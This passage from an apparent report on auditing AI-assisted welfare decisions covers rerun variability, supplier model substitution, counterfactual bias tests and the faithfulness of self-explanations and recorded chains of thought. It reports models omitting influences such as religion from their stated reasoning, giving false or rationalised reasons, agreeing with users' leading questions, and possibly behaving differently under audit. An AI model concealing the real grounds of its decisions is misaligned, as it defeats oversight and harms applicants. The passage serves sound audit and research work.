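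LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. An agency that runs its own model could use this option, but one that buys answers from a supplier has less control. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs. OpenAI lets them set a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices, and returns a code that helps them notice changes in the system.

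### How much decisions vary

Running a model again can change its decision as well as the wording of its reasons, which would give Mrs Lind a stronger complaint. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), researchers had several models score 572 CVs seven times. Up to 18% of the shortlist changed between runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, and up to 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because these models gave many applicants the same score at the cut-off. The researchers could not reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, because models that reason before answering accepted only the default setting.

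Some models vary little or not at all. One model in the hiring test gave identical results every time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent comparison questions twice to five models built to make choices rather than write text. Four made the same choice both times in every case, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases.

An auditor also can't tell much about a particular case from an average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that about 14% of two language models' verdicts would change on a rerun, but many questions always got the same verdict, while the verdicts on others split almost evenly. The unstable cases tend to be borderline. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, verdicts changed over five runs only where the model's average probability was within ten points of 50%. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model decided 310 borderline refund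 and claim cases, written for the study, four times each. It approved 65 of them in some runs and refused them in others. An auditor therefore has to rerun the disputed case to see whether its verdict changes.

### Twenty reruns of Mrs Lind's case

Suppose the policy does not allow a deduction for the daughter's cooking, and the auditor has set the acceptable range at 24 to 26 hours, the middle half of the assessors' corrected figures. The auditor now reruns the case 20 times, and 13 of the reruns award under 24 hours. That is 65%, but 20 reruns are few, so the auditor should report an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

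(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of reruns, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.65 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 43% to 82%. If the auditor could repeat the rerun indefinitely, the share of awards under 24 hours would probably lie in that interval.

This calculation assumes that the reruns are independent. The auditor should switch off caching, which returns a stored answer when a request is repeated, because otherwise the 20 reruns could be one answer repeated 20 times. Spreading the reruns over several days also helps, since the load on the server varies.

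Even at 43% or 82%, both kinds of award are common, so whether Mrs Lind received less than 24 hours depended partly on chance. The award was arbitrary in the sense that her needs and the policy can't explain the difference, because they were the same in every rerun.

The reruns don't show whether the award was correct. If the range starts at 24 hours, the award of 22 would have been too low even if all 20 reruns had returned it. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, found that one model gave the same answer every time on 24 of 30 questions, three of them wrong, and another did so on 25, four of them wrong.

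If the policy does allow the deduction, the full range is 21 to 25 hours and 22 is acceptable, even though chance helped determine it. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that a person has grounds to overturn a decision when equally well-supported models make conflicting predictions about her. The same argument could apply to a single model whose reruns conflict. The argument is good when only one answer can be right, as when predicting whether a borrower will repay. It is weaker for care hours, because the policy may support both 22 and 25, and a new decision would only give Mrs Lind another draw from the same range.

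Human assessors also differ, so the auditor can compare the spread of the reruns with the spread of the assessors' figures. The model may vary more. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model agreed less about the legal issues in court judgments than two human experts did (78.3% against 88.1% on a common measure of agreement). If Mrs Lind's reruns vary more than the assessors' figures, the agency can hardly claim that 22 hours reflects a careful weighing of her needs. The agency could cheaply reduce this variation by running the model several times for each applicant and using the middle figure, but that would not correct a model that usually awards too little.

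The auditor can also use reruns to check the record. Suppose none of the 20 reruns returns exactly 22 hours. The Wilson interval for how often the model returns that figure runs from 0 to 16%, so the recorded model may still have produced it. But the auditor should ask whether the record has the wrong version or settings, and whether the caseworker ran the model several times and kept one result. A single rerun that returns 22 is much weaker evidence about the record, because a different version could easily have proposed the same number.

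### Did the declared model produce the award?

A rerun is of little use if a different model made the original proposal. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that when a customer requests a model by name, nothing in the exchange proves that the named model wrote the reply. A supplier can save money by using a smaller model or a *quantized* one, which stores its parameters less precisely. The same paper cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services gave outputs that did not match the models they advertised. Suppliers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks.

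The method compares the supplier's output with a trusted copy of the model. The verifier needs the original prompt, output, settings and seed. It feeds the prompt and output into the trusted copy and works out which token the copy would have picked at each position. The score for a position is zero if the tokens match, and otherwise depends on how strongly the copy favours its own token. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the small differences that arise between machines that run the model correctly.

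When the supplier was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method detected a heavily quantized model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but subtler changes typically required 1,000 to 5,000. A single decision may not contain enough text for this test. Mrs Lind's award came with only a short paragraph of reasons, and an altered model may well have written the same one. The auditor could instead test many outputs the agency received on the same day. If they all match, the declared model probably produced her award too, unless the supplier switched models only some of the time.

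The method also requires a trusted copy of the model, which an auditor can obtain if the model's parameters are published but usually can't if the model is commercial. Karvonen and his co-authors tested another method, which compares a model's internal calculations and detects heavy quantization from just two tokens. But the supplier must save the data when the model runs, and the data show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

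A cryptographic proof would be stronger evidence. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes 2,646 seconds per token with a fairly small model, or about three days for a 100-token paragraph. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) estimates that such proofs take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as producing the original answer. Many of the alternatives need access that suppliers do not give, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). For most agencies, the best available evidence will be a version number logged when the decision was made and confirmed by the supplier.

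### Changing one feature

Mrs Lind suspects that a man with the same needs would have received more hours. The auditor can change her sex in the file and run the case again. If a statistical model always gives the same score for the same inputs, one run of each version is enough. But a language model can give different awards for the same file, so one pair of runs is nearly worthless. If the model awards under 24 hours in 65% of runs on her original file, two runs on that file will fall on opposite sides of 24 hours about 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35).

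The auditor must therefore run both versions of the file many times. Suppose 13 of 20 runs on the original file award under 24 hours, compared with 9 of 20 on the changed file. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −10 to 50, so sex may have had no effect. If 200 runs of each version gave the same percentages, the interval would be about 10 to 30 points, and the auditor could conclude that the model treats the two files differently. Software is easier to test this way than a human assessor, who could not decide the same case 400 times without remembering it.

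Even this result would not prove that sex lowered Mrs Lind's own award. Out of every 100 runs on her file, 65 give a low award, compared with 45 on the man's. At least 20 of the 65 low awards would not have been low for a man, but the auditor can't tell whether hers was one of them. Her sex raised her risk of a low award, which is a good reason for the agency to decide her case again without that influence.

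Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. They also argue that a forbidden influence is not excused because other changes would also have altered the decision. Suppose Mrs Lind would have received more hours if her arthritis had been worse, and also if she had been a man. The agency cannot answer her complaint by pointing to the arthritis.

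The reliability of a counterfactual test depends on how the auditor changes the file. If the auditor replaces "Mrs" with "Mr" but the daughter's note still mentions "my mother", the contradiction itself may affect the model's output. Changing her age from 81 to 41 would make her about as old as her daughter. Huang and Grote note that features are seldom independent, as when a higher income also leads to higher savings. The auditor has to change every detail that would otherwise make the file inconsistent, but not her care needs, because those are a legitimate reason for a different award.

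The file may also contain *proxies*, details from which a model can infer a characteristic that the auditor has removed. Mrs Lind's former job or her membership of a women's choir could indicate her sex. So even if the award stays the same after the auditor changes her title and pronouns, her sex may still have affected it through those details.

The auditor should also test combinations of characteristics. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected applicant would not have got an interview if only their race or only their sex had been different, but would have got one as a white man. An auditor who tested race and sex separately would miss this. The three characteristics in Mrs Lind's policy give seven combinations to test, and ten would give 1,023. The auditor should choose which counterfactuals to test, because an agency could leave out the awkward ones.

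The most useful counterfactual test for Mrs Lind may be to add the missing discharge note. Suppose that with the note, only 4 of 20 runs award under 24 hours, down from 13. The difference is 45 percentage points, with an interval of about 18 to 72, so the omission probably mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues' grounds for overturning a decision include false information about the person and overlooked evidence that would change the decision. But if adding the note changed nothing, that would not show that the omission was harmless, because the model may give too little weight to falls in general, which would itself be a fault.

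### A counterfactual audit of hiring decisions

Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026) proposes querying the system twice for every decision. One query scores the applicant as she is. For the other, the auditor changes her protected characteristics, and known proxies for them, to those of the group that does best, but leaves her qualifications unchanged. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

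Barach had no commercial hiring system to test, so he trained simple statistical models on two public datasets. One, *Adult*, contains American census records, and he treated an income above $50,000 as if it were selection for a job. The protected characteristics were sex, race and being over 40. The other, COMPAS, contains data on defendants. There, the favourable outcome was a low-risk assessment and the protected characteristic was race.

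In the *Adult* test set of 14,653 people, changing the protected characteristics reversed 8.0% of the decisions. About 130 decisions (0.90% of the total) were rejections that would have become acceptances. In COMPAS, 2.7% of decisions changed, nearly all of them unfavourable ones. Barach then ranked the *Adult* decisions by how far the score had moved. The top 5% included 55% of the people whom the protected characteristics had harmed, compared with 6% when he chose people by group. A reversed decision had a 96% chance of ranking above an unreversed one, compared with 67% when he ranked by group.

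These last figures show that the method is consistent with its own definition of bias, but not that its results would match the judgment of a court or an experienced reviewer about which applicants suffered discrimination. Barach defines a biased decision as one that reverses when the protected characteristics change. The two queries show directly whether that happens, so an auditor who has run both does not need a ranking to find the reversed decisions.

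One rejected applicant's score rose by about 38 points, from 28.1 to 66.3, when her protected characteristics were changed. This is strong evidence that those characteristics determined the outcome in this model. The accompanying explanation is weaker. It attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of 21.51, which leaves almost 17 points unexplained. Barach calculated these amounts with a simplified model of the system, so they may not match the system's own behaviour. An auditor could report the reversal, but should not tell the applicant how much each characteristic lowered her score.

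The method also misses indirect influences. Reversing every flagged decision in *Adult* raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%. It stayed below the 80% that American regulators use as a guideline, because qualifications such as education and working hours were related to sex and race. Whether a system may use such features depends on the criterion. If the audit did not flag the decision about an applicant, she has learned only that changing the characteristics it tested did not reverse her outcome.

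### Probing similar cases

An auditor can test many variations of Mrs Lind's file and look for a pattern. Reordering the documents should not change the award, while adding a second fall should raise it. Changing her religion or ethnic origin should have no effect, because the policy forbids using either to set the award. The auditor should write down the expected result of each change beforehand, since almost any odd result can look suspicious afterwards.

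The auditor also needs to compare any changes in the system's answers with those that occur when the same test is rerun unaltered. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, the model Jev changed 4 of 90 answers when researchers altered the number or order of the answers it had to give. It also changed 4 of 90 when they altered nothing, so the alterations may have had no effect.

Details that nobody has thought to forbid may influence a decision more than forbidden ones such as demographics. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models in ten areas of decision-making. Changing demographic details reversed 2.2% of decisions on average, while signals of authority reversed 5.8% and changes in how the case was framed reversed 5.0%. In finance, authority and framing each reversed more than 20%. In Mrs Lind's case, the auditor could add the title "Professor" to her doctor's signature, leave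 the rest of the letter unchanged, and check whether the award rises.

A fault in similar cases does not necessarily affect the disputed one. Freiesleben and colleagues describe an explanation indicating that a loan applicant would have a better chance of approval if she asked for a larger loan. This suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but she may still have been a bad risk. If the care model awards fewer hours after three falls than after two, it has a fault, but Mrs Lind's file mentions only one fall. To connect a fault with her award, the auditor has to show that it affects a file with her details.

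*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested whether a language model could do this kind of probing. The researchers trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or made the predicted risk jump at a point with no medical significance. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It was not told which ones had planted flaws, and could only submit patients' details and read the predictions.

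It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so repeating them added little evidence. Liu and Yang therefore treated the result as 24 observations instead of 72, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. A program they had written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, though they knew what kinds of flaw it had to look for.

But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. An auditor should therefore treat these reports as leads and check each one with further queries before including it in a finding.

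The flaws were also large, and the instructions named the three types of problem to look for. One type lowered a patient's predicted risk, for example from 50% to 27%, but only for groups containing 6% to 13% of patients, so even a confirmed flaw of this type would matter to a particular patient only if she belonged to the group. The stroke models also had just 25 inputs. A home-care file contains ordinary prose, which the auditor could vary in far more ways, so a search that works well on the stroke models may miss much more in Mrs Lind's case.

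### How much access does one decision require?

All the tests in the stroke study's main comparison used black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, rejects five of their objections in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Casper and colleagues object that an auditor with only black-box access may never try the unusual inputs that expose a fault, and cannot study the parts of a system separately. They also object that a system can pass statistical tests despite flawed reasoning, that methods for explaining it from outside are often unreliable, and that queries offer little help in repairing it.

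O'Neil replies that she doesn't have to guess which inputs to try, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. She agrees that queries do not reveal which part of a system failed, but thinks finding that part is a job for engineers. She thinks an auditor should decide whether a system is harming people, and that an auditor who was also paid to repair it would have an incentive to find problems. She does not mind if a system's reasoning is flawed, as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests.

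Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between these two. They treat black-box access as the minimum because the same training data and design documents could lead to many models, and only the finished model shows how the system behaves. They accept that an auditor may need more, for instance to learn what the developers intended. Their claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to what the system would do in practice is too strong, because a system may behave differently under audit.

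O'Neil's argument works well for groups, but much less so for one decision. Historical data may show that women receive as many hours as men with similar needs, but Mrs Lind's sex could still have lowered her own award. The auditor also needs to examine the parts of the system separately. The discharge note may have arrived too late, the model may have given it no weight, or the caseworker may have dismissed it, and each leads to a different finding. An auditor who can only submit a file and read the final award cannot tell which happened.

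However, the auditor may not need the model's parameters to do so. The log, the instructions and the unedited output would often be enough. White-box access is very useful with fixed-rule software, but a large language model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read as reasons. When Liu and Yang gave their auditing model access to the parameters of two small neural networks, its descriptions became only slightly more accurate (0.951 instead of 0.947, where 1 is perfect). Results from two small networks are weak evidence about language models, but they are a reason not to assume that more access always produces a better audit.

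More access helps with specific problems. An auditor with a full copy of the model can check which version produced an output, or run the model in a deterministic mode. An auditor who can see token probabilities may find that 22 and 25 hours were almost equally likely. But if the model wrote its reasons before the number, those probabilities would depend on the reasons, and the auditor would still need to rerun the model.

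Cen and Alur's position therefore fits a single decision best, provided the auditor can query the exact version that made it and see the records of each step. If the supplier has withdrawn the version that ran on 16 March, tests of its successor show only how the successor behaves. The auditor should then report that nobody can test the original model, and judge the 22 hours from the file, the policy and the assessors' figures.

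## Does a model's own explanation show why it decided?

The model that proposed 22 hours for Mrs Lind also wrote a short paragraph of reasons. If those reasons described how the model arrived at 22, the auditor could check each one against the policy and would need far fewer reruns. Whether the reasons describe that process depends partly on the kind of explanation the model gave.

### Three things people call explanations

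Some models are simple enough to read. Suppose the agency used a formula that gives everyone 4 hours, adds 2 hours for each task the applicant cannot do alone, and adds 4 more for living alone. Mrs Lind lives alone and needs help with seven tasks, so she gets 4 + 14 + 4 = 22 hours. This sum fully explains the award because it is the calculation that produced it. The auditor can also see that she would have got 18 hours if she had lived with her daughter. The sum does not show whether the policy allows 4 hours for living alone, or whether seven tasks is the right count. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of explanation tools, lists decision trees, linear regression and rule-based systems among the models that people can read.

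When nobody can read a model, analysts use a separate tool to approximate its behaviour. One, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the features of the case, using a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a statistical model gives someone like Mrs Lind 14 hours if she has neither arthritis nor poor balance, 16 with arthritis alone, 17 with poor balance alone, and 22 with both. Arthritis adds 2 hours if it is counted before poor balance and 5 if counted after, so SHAP credits it with the average, 3.5. Poor balance adds 3 or 6 hours and is credited with 4.5 by the same method. The two credits add up to the 8-hour difference between 14 and 22.

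A different tool might remove one condition at a time from the full case. It would attribute 5 hours to arthritis and 6 to poor balance, a total of 11, although there are only 8 hours to explain. Both tools calculate correctly, but they define "added" differently. An auditor who told Mrs Lind that arthritis added 3.5 hours would have to say which definition the figure depends on.

These tools often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically. Before reporting a disagreement, an auditor should check that both tools explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline case, and have taken enough samples.

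Even a single tool can give different explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), SHAP gave different explanations for models that made the same predictions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that some gap is unavoidable when a tool can only submit inputs and read outputs. A tool's explanation is useful for finding features to test, but it is not a record of the model's calculation.

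Mrs Lind's paragraph is a *self-explanation*, the reason a language model gives for its own output. Unlike SHAP's figures, it does not have to add up to the award. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it seems to people, from its *faithfulness*, how far it names what actually caused the decision. It cites studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. The phrases in Mrs Lind's award letter, "moderate needs" and "family support", would sound plausible for thousands of applicants.

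### Asking the model afterwards

Suppose the auditor asks the model in September why it awarded 22 hours in March. The model has no memory of March. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls LLMs "Memory-less Functions" in a section heading. The software does not normally keep the many intermediate values that the model calculated when it processed Mrs Lind's file. To answer the auditor, the model needs the file, the award and the question as text, and it generates new text from them.

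The new explanation may still be right. If the auditor gives the original file to the same version of the model, it will repeat much of the original calculation, and whatever influenced the award may influence the explanation too. But the prompt now contains the number 22, so the model can justify 22 without having any reason to arrive at it. The auditor can test for this by telling the model that it awarded 26 hours. If it defends 26 as fluently as 22, its account of either figure is weak evidence.

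People can also justify choices they did not make. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers handed participants a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest defended the face as their choice.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with the people who use them. If an auditor asks "Did you overlook the fall?", the model may say yes because the question suggests that answer. A neutral question avoids this problem, but it cannot recover the calculation made in March.

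Asking for reasons can change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between gambles and to give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical justification. Asking for an explanation affected every model's choices, though it affected models trained for mathematical reasoning much less than conversational ones. Care assessments are unlike gambles with stated odds, but the finding is a good reason to rerun Mrs Lind's case with the original instructions. If the agency did not ask for reasons in March, an auditor who adds that request is testing a different procedure.

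### Reasoning recorded at the time

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. If the agency logged these steps on 16 March, nobody could have written them in response to Mrs Lind's complaint. The steps may also have influenced the award, because a language model generates each word from the text before it. If they count washing and dressing for only six days and the total includes the same mistake, the auditor has probably found the cause of the missing 45 minutes. Reasons that the model wrote after it stated the award could not have influenced it, so the log should preserve the order of the text. The log should also show whether the text is the full reasoning or a summary.

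However, recorded reasoning may leave out something that changed the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Another language model suggested features that might matter. For each feature, the researchers created two versions of an application that differed, as far as possible, only in that feature. They reported an unmentioned influence if two conditions held:

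- the feature shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance could explain
- the model cited the feature as a justification in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one. It did not cite religion in either. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed the influence of religion in about seven of every eight such responses.

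Other influences also went unmentioned. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, and some approved more loans when the application was in a formal tone. Models also differed in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a feature does not show whether it affected the decision, since Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant.

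The loan and admissions applications were synthetic, and the automatic edits may have changed more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues removed 42% of the proposed features because of such problems, and they accept that some flawed ones may remain. They also don't settle whether a particular influence is improper. Still, the loan example shows that a full written justification can omit what changed the outcome, so an explanation that doesn't mention Mrs Lind's sex is not evidence that her sex had no effect.

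Developers have been cautious about this kind of evidence. Anthropic said in its October 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it did not have "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). That paper, written by a team that included a Google DeepMind researcher, proposed a new measure and found that both a model's recorded reasoning and the explanations it gives to users helped to predict what the model would do.

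### How researchers measure faithfulness

Nobody can look up the true cause of a language model's decision and compare it with the explanation, so researchers usually test explanations by changing something and observing both the decision and the stated reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from wanting to be helpful to wanting to take the credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

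A good measure must also penalise explanations that mention everything. Suppose researchers make many such insertions and count four results:

- a: the decision changed and the explanation mentioned the insertion
- b: the decision changed but the explanation did not mention it
- c: the decision stayed the same but the explanation mentioned it
- d: the decision stayed the same and the explanation did not mention it.

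The correlation between influence and mention is then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The phi coefficient (φ) is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the insertions that changed the decision, and about 0 if the mentions are unrelated to influence. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change a care award, and the model's explanations mention 10 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Then φ = (10 × 72 − 10 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 18 × 82), or about 0.42. The explanations give some information about which insertions mattered, but they miss half of them.

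Cheah and colleagues used this idea to train two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They rewarded a model when it mentioned an insertion that had changed its decision, or left out one that had not. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. They also tried training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion would change their decision. This taught the models to recognise influences, but not to mention them in their explanations.

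Learning to disclose one kind of influence did little to help models disclose another. Some models learned to disclose the influence of randomly inserted words, and others learned to disclose the influence of opinions that a user had expressed. Llama trained on random words became slightly better at disclosing the influence of users' opinions, but training on opinions did not help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Training a model to disclose one kind of influence therefore does not show that the model will disclose the effect of an applicant's sex.

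Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this sort suit language models. The same input can produce different answers, and even removing a comma may change the answer. A model can also rely on what it learned in training instead of the text it received, so its answer may stay the same after a researcher deletes the words that supposedly justified it. Researchers can deal with much of the variation in answers by repeating runs and making control edits. The possibility of an unchanged answer is a weaker objection, because if the cited words make no difference, the explanation was at best incomplete.

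### Supplying the missing fact

Language models often justify rejecting an option by naming something it lacks. Rastogi tested such reasons using questions from a public dataset about films and people. A model read several short profiles, chose one candidate, and named another it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then supplied the missing information and asked again.

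In one example, a model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. The sentence was false, but the test concerned only whether the profile mentioned the director's death. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice. It also kept that choice when he added either sentence to the profile of a film it had not mentioned.

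The main comparison covered about 380 questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each choosing among four candidates. In 25 cases, only the missing fact moved the model's choice to the edited candidate, and in 7 cases, only the irrelevant sentence did. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 8.26. In the remaining 350 or so cases, either both sentences moved the choice to that candidate or neither did. The stated reason therefore mattered in some cases, but this result does not show that it mattered in most.

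Rastogi made twelve comparisons, which increases the risk that at least one looks significant by chance. The main result remained significant after a correction for this (p = 0.021). He had designed the experiment to test whether the fact would also have more effect than the irrelevant sentence when added to a candidate the model had not mentioned. It did, in 17 cases against 6, but this result did not remain significant after the correction (p = 0.2428). The main result was also not significant when he repeated the test with three other models, or with the original three choosing between six candidates.

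The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to candidates' profiles. With six candidates, the sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to an unmentioned candidate's, in 36 cases against 9 (corrected p = 0.0008). The rejected candidate was often the runner-up, so almost any change to that profile might have altered the choice. An auditor who added a missing fact and saw the decision change could easily mistake this effect for proof of the stated reason.

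The most useful finding for auditors came from a simpler check. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific defect, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Anyone could have discovered this by reading the profile, without rerunning the model. The finding shows that the stated complaint was false, though not what caused the rejection.

The experiment covered only small, open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the questions depended on birth dates, death dates, parents or film directors. The missing facts also fitted the profiles more naturally than the irrelevant sentences did. In cases where both fitted about equally well, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

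Measurement errors nearly changed the conclusions too. Rastogi's first program for reading the answers sometimes recorded a model's choice as the candidate it had just rejected. It made this error in 17.1% of the responses that he could check, and would have produced six significant results instead of four. An auditor who uses software to read hundreds of reruns should check a sample of its readings against the text.

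In Mrs Lind's case, the earlier test of adding the discharge note needs a similar control. Adding the note reduced awards under 24 hours from 13 in 20 runs to 4. The auditor should also test a hospital letter of the same length on an irrelevant matter, such as a routine hearing test. If low awards drop to 4 with that letter too, the model may be responding to any hospital letter, and the result would not show that Mrs Lind's fall mattered.

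### Explanations that help predict a model's behaviour

Mayne and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age. An observer who reads this should be better at predicting the model's answer for a similar but younger patient. The improvement is the *simulatability gain*:

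gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the observer is already right 90% of the time, the gain cannot exceed 10 points. The researchers therefore divide it by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points. The normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%, which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removed. A negative figure means the explanation made the predictions worse.

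The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The seven datasets covered subjects such as diabetes, income, employees who might leave a company, and moral dilemmas. Five other language models tried to predict each model's decisions. Explanations improved their predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model behaves, and it covers much more capable models than Rastogi's.

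The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful in all five model families, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that an outsider's explanations lack. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's. Across the five families, the outsider's explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. Most of the predictive value therefore came from information that another capable model could infer from the case and the answer.

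Some explanations misled all five observers into a wrong prediction, in about 6% to 9% of cases with the more capable models and about 15% with the weakest. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight ahead, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so the stated principle did not govern both choices.

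These results are averages over short cases with yes-or-no answers. A model whose explanations are usually helpful may still have given Mrs Lind a misleading one, and Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. The normalised gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to only 6% for moral dilemmas. When the policy leaves room for judgement, a care award may be more like a moral dilemma than a diagnosis.

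Their findings are compatible with the hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found. An explanation that names income and debt can predict most loan decisions correctly and still omit religion, which changed only a small share of them. The omission barely reduces the average score, but for an applicant whose religion changed the result, the explanation leaves out the factor that mattered most. Self-explanations are therefore better evidence about the main legitimate factors in a decision than about forbidden ones.

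### Asking what would have changed the answer

An auditor can also ask a model for the smallest change to a case that would alter its decision. The answer is a *counterfactual self-explanation*, and the auditor can check it by making the change and running the case again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models this way. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text to change its own answer, and classified the edited version.

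Larger models' edits changed the model's answer more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Larger models also changed more of the words that people had marked as relevant. But telling the models to identify the key reasons before editing made their explanations more convincing and less faithful, because the edits looked more like human reasoning but changed the answers less often.

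If the auditor asks the model what would have raised Mrs Lind's award to 26 hours, its answer might be a second fall. The auditor could check this by running the model twenty times with a second fall added to the file. Even if those runs awarded 26 hours, they would not show why the original award was 22, because several other changes might also have raised it. They also would not show whether the model gave enough weight to her actual fall.

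### Can a model observe its own workings?

Self-explanations would be stronger evidence if models could observe the calculations behind their answers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this ability to hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or words. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. A model can seem to have it when it does not. In one experiment, a model appeared to identify its own temperature setting, which controls how random its text is. A later study found that its answer followed the style of the text it had just written, which any reader could see, rather than the actual setting.

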